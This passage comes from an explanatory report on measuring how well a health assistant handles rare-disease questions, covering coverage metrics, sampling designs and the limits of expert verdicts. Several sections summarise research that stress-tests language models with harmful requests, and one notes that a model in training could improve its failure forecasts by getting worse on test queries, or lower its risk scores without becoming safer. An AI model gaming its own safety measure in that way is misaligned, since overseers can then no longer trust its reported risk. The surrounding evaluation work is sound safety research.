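About 25 points of the 65 per cent are topics that the sample missed, assuming that the specialists judged only sampled queries. The operator can reduce this part easily by sampling and sorting more traffic. The other 40 points are topics that the operator knows about but that have too few verdicts, and reducing them takes specialists' time. Until the sample grows, judged coverage can't rise above about 75 per cent, however many specialists the operator hires.

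An operator who picks the 53 most frequent topics in a sample and then measures their share of queries in the same sample will slightly overstate it, because some of those topics came up more often than usual by chance. Measuring the share in a second random sample removes this bias. With another 2,000 queries, the margin of error on a share of 35 per cent is about two percentage points.

Six months of work can accumulate 960 verdicts, enough for three on each of 320 topics. But when the operator replaces the model, the old verdicts may no longer apply to the assistant's answers, so the count has to start again unless someone shows that the answers have stayed the same.

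Judged coverage measures how much of the tail has been checked, not how good the answers are. If 30 per cent of the answers on a topic are wrong, all three verdicts will still be "acceptable" about a third of the time. The minimum of three is a convention, and an operator who wants to detect uncommon errors needs a much higher minimum or a way to combine verdicts across topics.

### Blind-spot mass and the weight of stakes

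Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose a closely related measure for machine-learning systems in general. They divide the situations a system may meet into "states", which correspond to topics here, and count how many examples of each state the available data contain. Blind-spot mass is the total share of use that falls in states with fewer than a chosen number of examples:

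B(τ) = sum of P(x) over all states x with N(x) < τ

P(x) is the share of use in state x, N(x) is the number of examples in that state, and τ is the threshold. If N(x) counts qualified verdicts instead of examples, judged coverage is 1 − B(τ).

Their risk-weighted form multiplies each state's share by a weight for the consequences of an error. They illustrate it with data from wearable motion sensors and a threshold of 150 examples. Climbing stairs makes up 8.0 per cent of the data and has a weight of 0.6, so it adds 0.048 to the total. Falling forwards is slightly rarer, at 7.3 per cent, but has a weight of 1, so it adds 0.073. Walking adds nothing because its 307 examples are above the threshold.

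The operator converts a weighted total of this kind into a percentage by dividing it by the total weight of all traffic. Suppose a fifth of the health assistant's rare-disease queries concern doses or drug interactions, and the operator gives them ten times the weight of the others. If judged coverage is 10 per cent for these queries and about 41 per cent for the rest, the unweighted figure is still 35 per cent, but the weighted figure is 19 per cent. The factor of ten is a judgement about harm that clinicians should make and the operator should publish, since a different factor would give a different result.

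Nobody can assign weights to topics that have never appeared, but the topics seen once can stand in for them. Instead of counting those topics, the operator adds up their weights and divides by n. This works for the same reason as the plain estimate. However, the weighted estimate cannot reveal a topic so rare that nothing like it has appeared and so dangerous that it outweighs everything else. Li, Hays and colleagues make the same point about their own method, noting that if the possible harm is unlimited, no amount of sampling can bound the expected harm from what the sample missed.

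Pal and colleagues also split a system's accuracy into two parts:

overall accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy in well-supported states + B × accuracy in blind states

What they call a ceiling on accuracy is an identity, true of any system. It limits overall accuracy only if accuracy in the blind states is known or assumed to be low. It is more useful as a measure of how uncertain overall accuracy is. If 97 per cent of the health assistant's answers are acceptable on topics with enough verdicts, and those topics carry 35 per cent of traffic, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 34 to 99 per cent. An operator who publishes the 97 per cent alone is assuming that the other 65 per cent of traffic is answered equally well.

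The paper reports a blind-spot mass of about 95 per cent, at a threshold of five examples, in two unrelated datasets. One contains 1,674 short recordings from wearable sensors. The other contains 275 hospital admissions from a public database, and uses the first four characters of the main diagnosis code as the state. Pal and colleagues take the match as evidence that poor coverage is a general property of deployed systems.

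The match is weaker evidence than it looks. For this comparison they divided the sensor data more finely than in their other experiments, and a different division would have given a different figure. In the hospital data, 261 of the 275 admissions (95 per cent) had a code with fewer than five examples, which is unsurprising with so few admissions and thousands of possible codes. The result does show that when a modest dataset is divided into many fine states, most of them have very few examples.

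The experiments also don't use the paper's Good-Turing estimate. They use observed frequencies instead, which give unseen states no weight, so the calculation would always return zero at a threshold of one example. At a threshold of five, it underestimates the blind-spot mass, and the true value for these states is probably above 95 per cent. The paper's definition is sound and the health assistant's operator could use it, but the 95 per cent figure is not evidence about chatbot traffic, because none of the experiments involves a language model.

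### How the choice of topics changes the figure

Pal and colleagues show the effect of finer topics on a public set of 1,533 sensor recordings. Sorting the recordings by activity alone gives 14 states, with an average of about 110 recordings each. Adding the tilt of the sensor gives 44 states, and also adding the intensity of movement gives 78, with an average of about 20 recordings each. Blind-spot mass rises with each refinement even though the recordings are the same, whereas merging states can never raise it.

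An operator can raise judged coverage, even unintentionally, by defining topics more broadly. If "health and wellness" is one topic, three verdicts are enough for 100 per cent coverage. If the operator sorts rare diseases into 15 groups by organ, 160 verdicts are enough for ten in each group, and coverage is still 100 per cent. Sorting by disease lowers it to 35 per cent. Dividing each disease by kind of question lowers it further, because the three verdicts on a disease may concern a dose, a warning sign and the address of a clinic, which leaves each of those topics with only one. If every query is its own topic, coverage is always zero because no topic can have three verdicts.

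Two queries belong in the same topic if learning that the answer to one is wrong should change a specialist's opinion of the answer to the other. Li, Hays and colleagues suggest a similar rule for failures, counting a failure as new if the fixes for earlier ones would not have prevented it. The operator can test a division into topics once it has verdicts. If two answers from the same topic receive the same verdict no more often than two answers from different topics, an answer's topic is a poor guide to its quality, and covering a topic with three verdicts is of little use.

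Estimates of coverage also depend on which items are counted. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, repeatedly asked language models to name diseases and used a variant of the Good-Turing method to estimate how many more each model would name if they kept asking. GPT-3.5 had already named an estimated 96 per cent of the total it would name when they counted only diseases of particular parts of the body, but 74 per cent when they counted all human diseases. For Qwen2.5, the same change raised the estimate from 82 to 100 per cent. An overseer therefore can't assume that broadening the subject will move the estimate the same way for every model.

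The sorter, whether a person or a model, also makes errors. "OTC deficiency", for example, is a urea cycle disorder, but a careless sorter could file it under over-the-counter medicines or treat the abbreviation and the full name as two diseases. If 100 of the 500 topics seen once are duplicates of more common topics, the unseen mass is 20 per cent rather than 25. Li, Xin and colleagues avoided most duplicates by matching every name to an identifier in a disease database, and the operator can do the same with Orphanet.

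Sorters also disagree more about some distinctions than others. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had one person label 194 conversations without seeing the model's labels. Agreement was high on whether a conversation was for work, coursework or personal use, with a kappa of 0.82 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Kappa was only 0.55 on whether the user was asking, delegating a task or expressing themselves. When the model labelled a conversation as "expressing", the person agreed about a third of the time. Thousands of rare diseases are harder to tell apart than these categories, so the health assistant's operator should have a clinician sort a few hundred of the same queries, then recalculate the coverage figures with the clinician's labels.

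Traffic also differs between systems and changes over time. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) used the same scheme to classify three public collections of chatbot conversations. Requests for information appeared in 34 per cent of conversations in one collection and 58 per cent in another, and role-play in 3 per cent of one and 9 per cent of another. An operator therefore cannot take its topic shares from a public dataset. It cannot rely on last year's sample either. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, writing made up more than 40 per cent of Brazilian conversations for a short time before its share fell sharply.

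Williams and colleagues sampled traffic from a long period to cover seasonal variation, but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been a better guide. Li, Hays and colleagues' method can correct for a difference between sampled and future traffic, but only if the tester knows how much more or less common each kind of task will be. Testers can realistically know this when they have deliberately sampled some topics more heavily, but not when a new drug or a television documentary suddenly makes parents ask about a disease.

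The operator can check the estimate by sorting the next month's sample with the same rules and measuring the share of queries whose topics were absent from the first sample. If the estimate was 25 per cent and the share is 31 per cent, the gap is too large to be sampling error, and either the traffic or the sorter has changed. To tell which, the operator can rerun the current sorter on the old sample.

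### What to report

An outsider can interpret a coverage figure only if the operator states how it was calculated, including the dates of the sample, the traffic excluded, the method for identifying rare-disease queries, and the definition of a topic, with examples. The operator should define topics before counting verdicts, preferably using an external list such as Orphanet, because someone who already knows where the verdicts fall can define topics in a way that inflates coverage.

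The report should then give the following figures:

- the number of topics in the sample, and how many occur once, twice and three times
- the unseen mass with its margin of error
- the share of queries that the sorter could not place, counted as uncovered
- judged coverage at one, three and ten verdicts per topic, both plain and weighted by stakes, with the weights
- judged coverage recalculated with topics one step coarser and one step finer

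The last item makes it easy to spot topics defined so broadly that they make coverage look better than it is. If coverage is 100 per cent by organ, 35 per cent by disease and close to zero by disease and kind of question, a reader can see that the specialists have sampled every branch of medicine but have checked hardly any particular kind of advice. As far as privacy allows, the operator should also name the largest and most dangerous topics without enough verdicts, so that the specialists know where the gaps are.

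## Choosing the cases experts see and estimating rare failures

A coverage report shows where verdicts are missing, but the operator still has to choose which 160 of the month's 20,000 rare-disease answers the specialists will judge. A random sample gives a fair estimate of how often the assistant fails, while a sample of suspicious-looking answers finds more failures to fix. Neither sample reveals much about failures that occur in fewer than one in a hundred answers. Researchers have developed two ways to estimate by computation how often those happen. For now, we assume that every specialist verdict is correct.

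### Random and stratified samples

Suppose that for 2,000 of the 20,000 queries, such as those about emergency doses, a wrong answer could cause serious injury. The assistant fails on 200 (10 per cent) of these high-stakes queries and on 360 (2 per cent) of the other 18,000, so it fails on 2.8 per cent of all queries. The operator doesn't know any of these rates and wants to estimate them.

The *standard error* of an estimate is its typical distance from the true value. For a failure rate p and n random verdicts, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 160 random verdicts and a true rate of 2.8 per cent, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points. About 95 per cent of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value, so the operator could easily report anything from almost zero to 5 per cent.

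The estimate is much less precise for the high-stakes group, because only about 16 of the 160 random verdicts will fall in it. Its standard error is 7.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the 10 per cent failure rate itself. In almost one month in five, the specialists would see no high-stakes failures, even though 200 users had received one.

In *stratified sampling*, the operator divides the queries into groups, or strata, and fixes the number of verdicts for each. If each group gets 80 verdicts, the standard error for high-stakes queries falls from 7.5 to 3.4 points. To estimate the overall rate, the operator multiplies each group's failure rate by its share of traffic and adds the results:

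overall rate = 0.1 × high-stakes rate + 0.9 × rate for the others

The standard error of this total is √(0.1² × 0.1 × 0.9/80 + 0.9² × 0.02 × 0.98/80), or about 1.4 points. The operator learns far more about the dangerous queries, and the overall standard error rises by only a tenth of a point. For the 18,000 other queries, the standard error rises from 1.2 to 1.6 points.

No division of the verdicts between these two groups would improve the overall estimate much. With the best division, about 31 verdicts for the high-stakes group and 129 for the others, the estimate's standard error is still 1.2 points. The main reason to stratify by stakes is to learn about the high-stakes group itself.

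### Weighting each verdict by its chance of selection

An operator who ignores how the sample was drawn will get the overall failure rate wrong. In the 80/80 split, the specialists will find about eight failures among the high-stakes answers and one or two among the others. Dividing the total by 160 gives 6 per cent, more than twice the true rate, because half of the verdicts are on high-stakes answers, which make up only a tenth of the traffic.

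*Inverse-probability weights* correct for this. Each high-stakes answer had an 80 in 2,000 chance of selection, so each one the specialists judge stands for 25 answers. Each of the others had an 80 in 18,000 chance and stands for 225. On average the eight high-stakes failures count for 200 and the 1.6 others for 360, which gives the correct total of 560. In general, if answer i has a chance πᵢ of selection, and yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate for N answers is:

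failure rate = (1/N) × sum of yᵢ/πᵢ over the answers judged

This estimate is right on average because a failure whose chance of selection is πᵢ counts as 1/πᵢ when it is selected, so its average contribution is 1. But if πᵢ is zero, the failure is never selected and contributes nothing. Reweighting the sample or collecting more verdicts can't correct for that omission, although more verdicts do make the estimate more precise.

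Operators easily create such blind spots. If the specialists judge only the 53 most common diseases, as in the coverage calculation, the other 65 per cent of rare-disease traffic has no chance of selection. The same is true of rare-disease queries that the sorter missed, and of conversations with attachments if the operator excludes them. Answers that users complain about are worth a specialist's time, but they have no usable weight because nobody knows how likely a user with a bad answer was to complain. The operator should count these cases separately and record every other answer's chance of selection when drawing the sample.

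### Looking for failures where they seem likely

With random sampling, specialists spend most of their time on good answers. In the example, 160 verdicts on randomly chosen answers reveal four or five failures. The operator could find more by choosing answers that show signs of trouble, such as the model's low confidence in its answer or a poor score from an AI judge.

Suppose an automatic check flags 1,000 of the 20,000 answers, and 300 of the flagged answers are wrong. The other 19,000 contain the remaining 260 failures. The table shows what happens as the operator assigns more of the expert verdicts to the flagged answers, with standard errors calculated as for the two strata above.

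| Verdicts on flagged answers | Verdicts on the rest | Failures found, on average | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (as in a random sample) | 152 | 4 to 5 | 1.3 points |
| 84 | 76 | 26 | 1.3 points |
| 120 | 40 | 37 | 1.8 points |
| 160 | 0 | 48 | No valid estimate |

Moving about half of the verdicts to flagged answers finds nearly six times as many failures without making the estimate of the overall failure rate less precise. Moving more than that makes the estimate worse. If only 40 verdicts go to unflagged answers, each represents 475 answers, so one extra failure among them raises the estimated overall rate by 2.4 percentage points. If all 160 verdicts go to flagged answers, the specialists find the most failures, but the operator learns nothing about the 260 failures among the unflagged answers. Even if the specialists judged all 1,000 flagged answers, the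 operator would know of only 300 failures and might report a rate of 1.5 per cent.

These figures depend on a flag that works fairly well. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) shows how estimates can become unstable when a method asks people for labels mainly where a predictive model is uncertain, but the model's uncertainty is a poor guide to its errors. In theory, an item's chance of selection should be proportional to the typical size of the model's error on it. But if the model is confident and wrong, an item with a large error gets a small chance of selection and therefore a huge weight, so the estimate varies widely depending on whether the sample includes it.

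They demonstrated this with a survey of Americans' approval of a presidential candidate. They deliberately trained the predictive model on little data, so its uncertainty measures were poor, and choosing people by those measures gave less accurate estimates than choosing them at random. To fix this, they mix the two methods, with more random selection when the uncertainty measures are unreliable. For large samples, they prove that the best mixture is never worse than random selection alone. But finding that mixture requires a good estimate of the model's errors, which a health assistant's operator who has seen only a few failures will not have.

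Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared such designs on answers that people had already labelled. They hid the labels, revealed a limited number under each design, and measured how far the resulting estimate was from the result with all the labels. The data included three collections of human preferences between chatbot answers, and answers from 19 systems to the same 1,000 questions with supporting sources.

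More complex methods often improved little, if at all, on a simple design that sorts answers into ten bands by automatic score, samples each band in proportion to its size, and weights each band's result by its share of all answers. Using the scores again to correct the estimate reduced its mean squared error by only a further 1 to 5 per cent in the main comparisons. Giving some bands more than their share of labels helped more in some datasets, but increased the error in others, where human verdicts varied even among answers with confident scores. When Liu and colleagues adapted the mixed method of Li, Zrnic and Candès to the 19 systems, it beat random selection for 18 of them but the simple design for only four.

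Their main comparisons used labels for a quarter of the answers, but the health assistant's specialists can judge fewer than one in a hundred. Dividing 160 verdicts among ten bands would leave 16 for each, and the operator might see no failures in most bands, so two or three bands are more practical. The warning about confident scores matters more here than it did in their data, because a model or an AI judge that lacks a fact about a rare disease may still give a confident score.

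### A random floor

An overseer should require the operator to reserve a fixed share of the verdicts for answers drawn at random from all the relevant traffic, whether or not they were flagged. This *random floor* gives every answer some chance of selection and limits how large any weight can become.

Some methods of choosing hard cases give certain errors no chance of being selected. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of research that uses language models to label text, tests a strategy that sends people only the texts on which the model reports the lowest confidence, so they never see texts that the model labels confidently but wrongly. The study also describes a method by Gligorić and colleagues that selects texts in proportion to their predicted error, mixed with 10 per cent uniform random sampling for stability.

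Setting aside ten per cent of expert verdicts for randomly chosen answers is too little for the health assistant. That would leave only 16 random verdicts, and an answer that no flag picked out would have a 1 in 1,250 chance of selection. One failure among such answers could add six percentage points to the estimated failure rate. If half of the verdicts go to randomly chosen answers, the lowest chance of selection is 1 in 250, and the same failure adds at most 1.25 points.

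The second row of the table describes this design. The operator draws 80 answers at random from all 20,000 and another 80 from the flagged answers. About four of the first 80 will be flagged. If the flag turns out to be worthless, the operator can ignore the second 80 and use the first 80 alone, so the standard error is 1.8 points at worst. An operator who worries more about high-stakes queries than flagged answers can draw the second 80 from answers to those queries instead, or from both groups.

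### When the specialists find nothing wrong

A month without failures is less reassuring than it sounds. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that 160 random answers are all acceptable is (1 − p)¹⁶⁰. The *rule of three* comes from asking how high p could be before such a result became surprising, which usually means a chance below 5 per cent:

(1 − p)¹⁶⁰ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives 160 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/160, or 1.9 per cent. In general, after n random verdicts without a failure, the operator can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

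For the health assistant, 1.9 per cent of 20,000 is about 375 wrong answers a month. If the true rate were 1 per cent, or 200 wrong answers a month, a monthly random sample of 160 would still contain no failures about one month in five.

The way the operator divides the verdicts also affects how many answers could still be wrong when experts find every answer they check acceptable. A random sample has about 16 verdicts on high-stakes queries, so up to 17 per cent of high-stakes answers, or about 340 a month, could still be wrong. With 80 verdicts on high-stakes queries, the limit falls to 3.75 per cent, or 75 a month. However, that leaves 80 verdicts for the other 18,000 queries, where up to 675 answers could be wrong, compared with about 375 with the 144 verdicts that a random sample would provide.

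To show that fewer than one answer in a thousand is wrong, the specialists would have to judge 3,000 random answers without finding a failure. At 160 a month, this would take nearly 19 months, and the operator would probably replace the model before then.

The rule assumes random selection. If the specialists approve 160 answers that the operator chose because they looked suspicious, the flag may be poor or the assistant may be good, but the 1.9 per cent figure doesn't apply to all traffic.

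### Why difficult test sets don't give failure rates

An operator might try to avoid these limits by using a published medical test already prepared by experts. One of the best known is HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026. It contains 525 tasks from conversations between clinicians and chatbots, each with a rubric. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) reports that OpenAI selected the tasks from 15,079 conversations by stratified sampling.

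OpenAI designed the test to be hard. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, the test includes the hardest conversations at 3.5 times their natural share, and about a third of the examples come from physicians who were looking for weaknesses in the models. OpenAI's product for clinicians, based on GPT-5.4, scored 59.0, compared with 43.7 for physicians' own answers.

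Including a larger share of hard cases in a test can raise a model's measured failure rate. Suppose hard cases make up 10 per cent of ordinary queries, and a model fails on 20 per cent of the hard cases and 2 per cent of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 3.8 per cent. If hard cases make up 35 per cent of a test, the same model fails on 8.3 per cent of the questions.

An evaluator who knew each case's chance of selection could correct for this by weighting. But the result would describe the 15,079 candidate conversations, which physicians wrote partly to make models fail. Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional* reports that OpenAI also filtered the examples for quality, representativeness and difficulty, and any conversation that a filter always rejects has no chance of selection. Weighting therefore can't turn the score into a failure rate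 for parents who ask a health assistant about a rare disease.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco explain that each answer earns or loses points under its rubric, and the score is the average share of the available points. The score therefore isn't a failure rate, even for the test's own questions. An answer with 59 per cent of the points may be safe but incomplete, or it may contain one dangerous mistake among much good advice. The score also depends on how the evaluator runs the test. In 115 of the 525 cases the user asks a follow-up question, and when Cruz and Rey-Blanco gave their system the whole conversation instead of only the last message, its score rose from 61.0 to 66.0.

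OpenAI reported that physicians who tried the same product before its release, in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work, rated 99.6 per cent of its responses safe and accurate. The gap between 59.0 and 99.6 does not measure how much harder the test is, because the first figure counts rubric points and the second counts acceptable answers. The 99.6 per cent is closer to a deployment rate, but only for clinicians who tried the product before launch. Patients ask different questions and are less likely to notice a mistake.

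Difficult tests are better for comparing models and finding weaknesses. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that ten leading models' scores on HealthBench Professional were still far apart in November 2026. In psychiatry, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 70 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 30. The median score ranged from 49 in psychiatry to 61 in obstetrics and gynaecology, and was only 42 for conditions that affect several body systems at once, as many rare diseases do. The psychiatry figure rests on at most 64 cases, so small differences between specialties mean little. A low score could help the operator decide where to seek specialists' verdicts, but it cannot replace them.

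### Forecasting the worst answers from a smaller test

The rule of three treats each answer as right or wrong, but a language model's answers to the same query can vary. A query that received a good answer today might receive a bad one once in a thousand attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small probabilities to forecast failures that never occurred during testing.

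A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that it produces a given failure. These chances add up across many users. If each of 20,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one is 86 per cent. Some queries are much riskier than others, and a test of 1,000 queries will probably miss the riskiest ones in a million, so the aim is to predict how risky those would be.

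The method converts each query's elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. A result from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If S is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then ln S is roughly a straight line:

ln S = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives −(ln n + b)/a. They then convert ψ back into a probability.

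Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in a hundred has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and the riskiest has a probability of 1 in 1,000. These probabilities correspond to scores of −2.22 and −1.93, so a tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.29 to the highest score. Extending the line gives a probability of about 0.6 per cent for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 2 per cent for the riskiest of 100,000. The operator would learn that some user may face a 1 in 50 chance of a dangerous answer, although the riskiest query in the test had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing one.

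The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance, then used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 would be. Across these settings and four Claude models, 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This rose to 86 per cent when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. In other tests, they forecast across up to three orders of magnitude.

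The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, although nearly all the probabilities involved were small. They were too low 34 per cent of the time, which is the dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is. An alternative method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72 per cent of the time.

Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would write one particular sentence or keyword, not whether it gave useful instructions. A computer can calculate that probability quickly without generating any answers. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers for each query and counted those that contained a keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would fail more than half the time. This test is closer to what an operator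 needs, but a keyword is still a simple sign of failure.

### When the riskiest kind of query is missing

Extending a straight line through the highest test scores is useful only if the riskiest queries in deployment follow the same pattern. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that this assumption can fail badly. They took real user prompts labeled toxic in a public collection of conversations and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

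They identify three sources of error. The first is chance in which queries the test includes. The second is curvature, since the highest scores may rise faster or more slowly than a straight line. The third is a rare kind of query that appears in deployment but not in the test. In one of their experiments, such queries made up 0.32 per cent of prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. No one could have estimated how risky the rare prompts were from the scores of the common ones.

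A health assistant is likely to have this problem, because about a quarter of future queries involve diseases that are missing from its sample of 2,000 queries. A forecast from that sample assumes that none of the missing diseases is especially dangerous.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test and a simulated deployment, forecast the deployment's highest scores from the test, and adjust the model to reduce the error. A model could also make the forecast accurate by becoming worse on the test queries. In one experiment without a safeguard against this, the forecast improved but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11 per cent to more than 50. Their main method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a query's risk.

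In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this method reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold on passwords outside the training set. Training the model directly against leaks reduced it less than sixfold. In a simulated maze with traps, the method reduced the error 14-fold, about as much as ordinary training to perform better did. The method also lowered the worst-case risk in both settings.

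Results on real prompts were more modest. The first attempts to train on the toxic prompts ruined the models' replies. A version designed to change the model as little as possible worked, and it reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 sets of prompts outside the training data. The largest model the researchers trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems probably have, and most of their risk scores depended on a single word.

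The approach is promising for developers, but they still need to know which queries are dangerous. Training requires risk scores for a set of queries as large and varied as the simulated deployment, including the rare kinds. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, and recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

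### Sampling from a copy that fails more often

To make such forecasts, an evaluator needs each query's elicitation probability. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, 500 attempts will miss it about 95 per cent of the time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of attempts needed with *importance sampling*. They sample answers from an altered copy of the model that is more prone to the failure, then correct the estimate for the alteration.

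The correction works like the inverse-probability weights for specialists' verdicts. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular answer, that answer counts for only a thousandth. With k answers from the copy, the estimate is:

failure probability = (1/k) × sum of h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model writes answer xᵢ, q(xᵢ) is the probability that the copy writes it, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if a judge calls it a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge calls 50 of the copy's 500 answers failures, and the copy was 1,000 times as likely as the original to write each of those 50. The estimate is then 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000.

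The estimate is right on average only if the copy can produce every failure that the original can. A dangerous answer that the copy never writes can't be selected, just like an answer that no sampling rule would send to a specialist. The estimate is also noisy when the copy fails in different ways from the original, because a few answers then receive most of the weight. Angell and colleagues therefore choose a copy that stays fairly close to the original.

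They tested the method on five small open models with 313 harmful requests. As a reference, they sampled 10,000 answers to each request from the original model. Llama-3.1-8B's most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of requests, but it gave at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts for 74 per cent of them. Across their tests, importance sampling matched the reference with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

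They also tried importance sampling on two failures closer to a health assistant's, hallucination and *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear). For each, they used 20 harmless but leading questions and two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination in these tests. The results show that the method can work, but not how often the models fail in ordinary use, because there were only 20 questions for each failure and they were chosen as likely to provoke it.

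When another model rephrased the harmful requests without trying to make them more effective, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it rose from about 1 in a million to 19 per cent. An operator therefore cannot assume that the risk estimated for one parent's question still applies when another parent asks the same thing in different words.

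Angell and colleagues then used the estimates from 30 per cent of the rephrased requests to forecast the highest risks in the other 70 per cent, and the forecasts were fairly accurate. But they had 25 versions of each request and split them at random, so almost every request in the larger group had other versions in the smaller one. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the method would forecast risks for entirely new kinds of query.

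To make the altered copy, the method also needs the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An operator who rents a commercial model does not have them and would have to ask the developer to run the test.

### Both methods need an automatic judge

Forecasting and importance sampling reduce the number of answers an evaluator has to examine, but still leave far more than specialists can judge. Testing 100 rare-disease queries with 500 answers each requires 50,000 verdicts, which would take the four specialists 26 years. A program or an AI judge has to recognise the failures instead. Jones and colleagues mostly looked for fixed words and sentences. Angell and colleagues used AI judges, and they acknowledge that a judge's mistakes carry over into the estimates.

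Some dangerous medical answers are easy to recognise automatically. For example, valproate, an epilepsy drug, can cause ammonia to build up in people with urea cycle disorders. A specialist could write down this risk once, and an AI judge could then check thousands of answers for recommendations to take the drug. The operator could estimate how often the mistake occurs, even if it is only once in 10,000 attempts. The same approach could find answers that fail to send a vomiting infant with one of these disorders to hospital.

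The method does not work for a parent's question about how much medicine to give again after an infant vomits a dose. The judge cannot recognise a wrong amount without knowing the right one, which may depend on how long ago the infant took the drug and how much stayed down. If the judge accepts a wrong dose every time, the estimated risk is zero, and more samples only make that estimate look more certain.

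## Getting reliable verdicts from very few experts

The sampling methods above treat every specialist verdict as correct. In practice, some verdicts are wrong, either because the person was not qualified to judge the answer or because a qualified person made a mistake. These errors do the most damage when failures are rare, because specialists can then wrongly reject more good answers than there are bad ones, making most of the failures they report false alarms. The operator needs to know who is giving the verdicts and how often they are wrong.

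### Credentials and reputation

An operator hiring a cardiologist can check a professional register and ask other cardiologists about the candidate. If a disease has only three specialists worldwide, the only peers to ask are the other two, who may be the candidate's co-authors or rivals.

The candidate's identity also needs checking. Hoffman (2026), in *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors*, reported for Semafor in October that expert networks, firms that sell clients access to specialists, were adding identity checks and questions designed to trip up AI avatars. The demand came from investors looking for people who understand AI, but an operator who recruits physicians online could be deceived in the same way. Physicians are easier to verify than most experts because the operator can look up their licence and call them through their hospital's switchboard.

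A good reputation among peers is weaker evidence of expert performance than it seems. In the workshops described in *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), participants tended to rate colleagues with more years of experience more highly, with correlations of about 0.5. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018), a review of ways to collect expert judgements, reports that peer ratings in the 2011 study's six panels did not correspond to how well people performed.

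The evidence on formal credentials is mixed. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* (2025), people with a relevant formal qualification correctly judged whether skin around a wound had been softened by moisture 85 per cent of the time, significantly more often than those without one. Years of experience made no significant difference. But *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023) found that education, publications and experience were not linked to how accurately people predicted which research findings would hold up when repeated. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (2017), researchers were no more accurate about studies in their own area, but were more optimistic about them.

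Recognising a dangerous dose is more like recognising a damaged wound than like forecasting an experiment, so requiring a qualification in the relevant disease is reasonable, but not enough on its own. The replicability study also found that more accurate participants were more likely to say a claim lay outside their expertise. The operator should therefore pay specialists even for cases they return as outside their field, so that they don't have a reason to guess.

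### When experience makes intuition trustworthy

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement for much of his career, and Gary Klein studied the skill of firefighters and nurses. They expected to disagree about expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agree on two conditions for trusting it. The situation must contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

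Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Experts who made long-term political forecasts met neither and did no better than ordinary newspaper readers.

The same physician can meet the conditions for one question and not for another, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". A metabolic physician who adjusts a drug and sees the infant's ammonia level a few hours later gets quick feedback on the dose. But the physician may not learn for ten years, if ever, whether the treatment affected the child's schooling. Nobody has had much practice with a disease known in a dozen patients. Without feedback or practice, a physician may still be able to judge an answer by reasoning from the biochemistry or published cases, so the operator should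 ask for the reasons for the verdict as well as the verdict.

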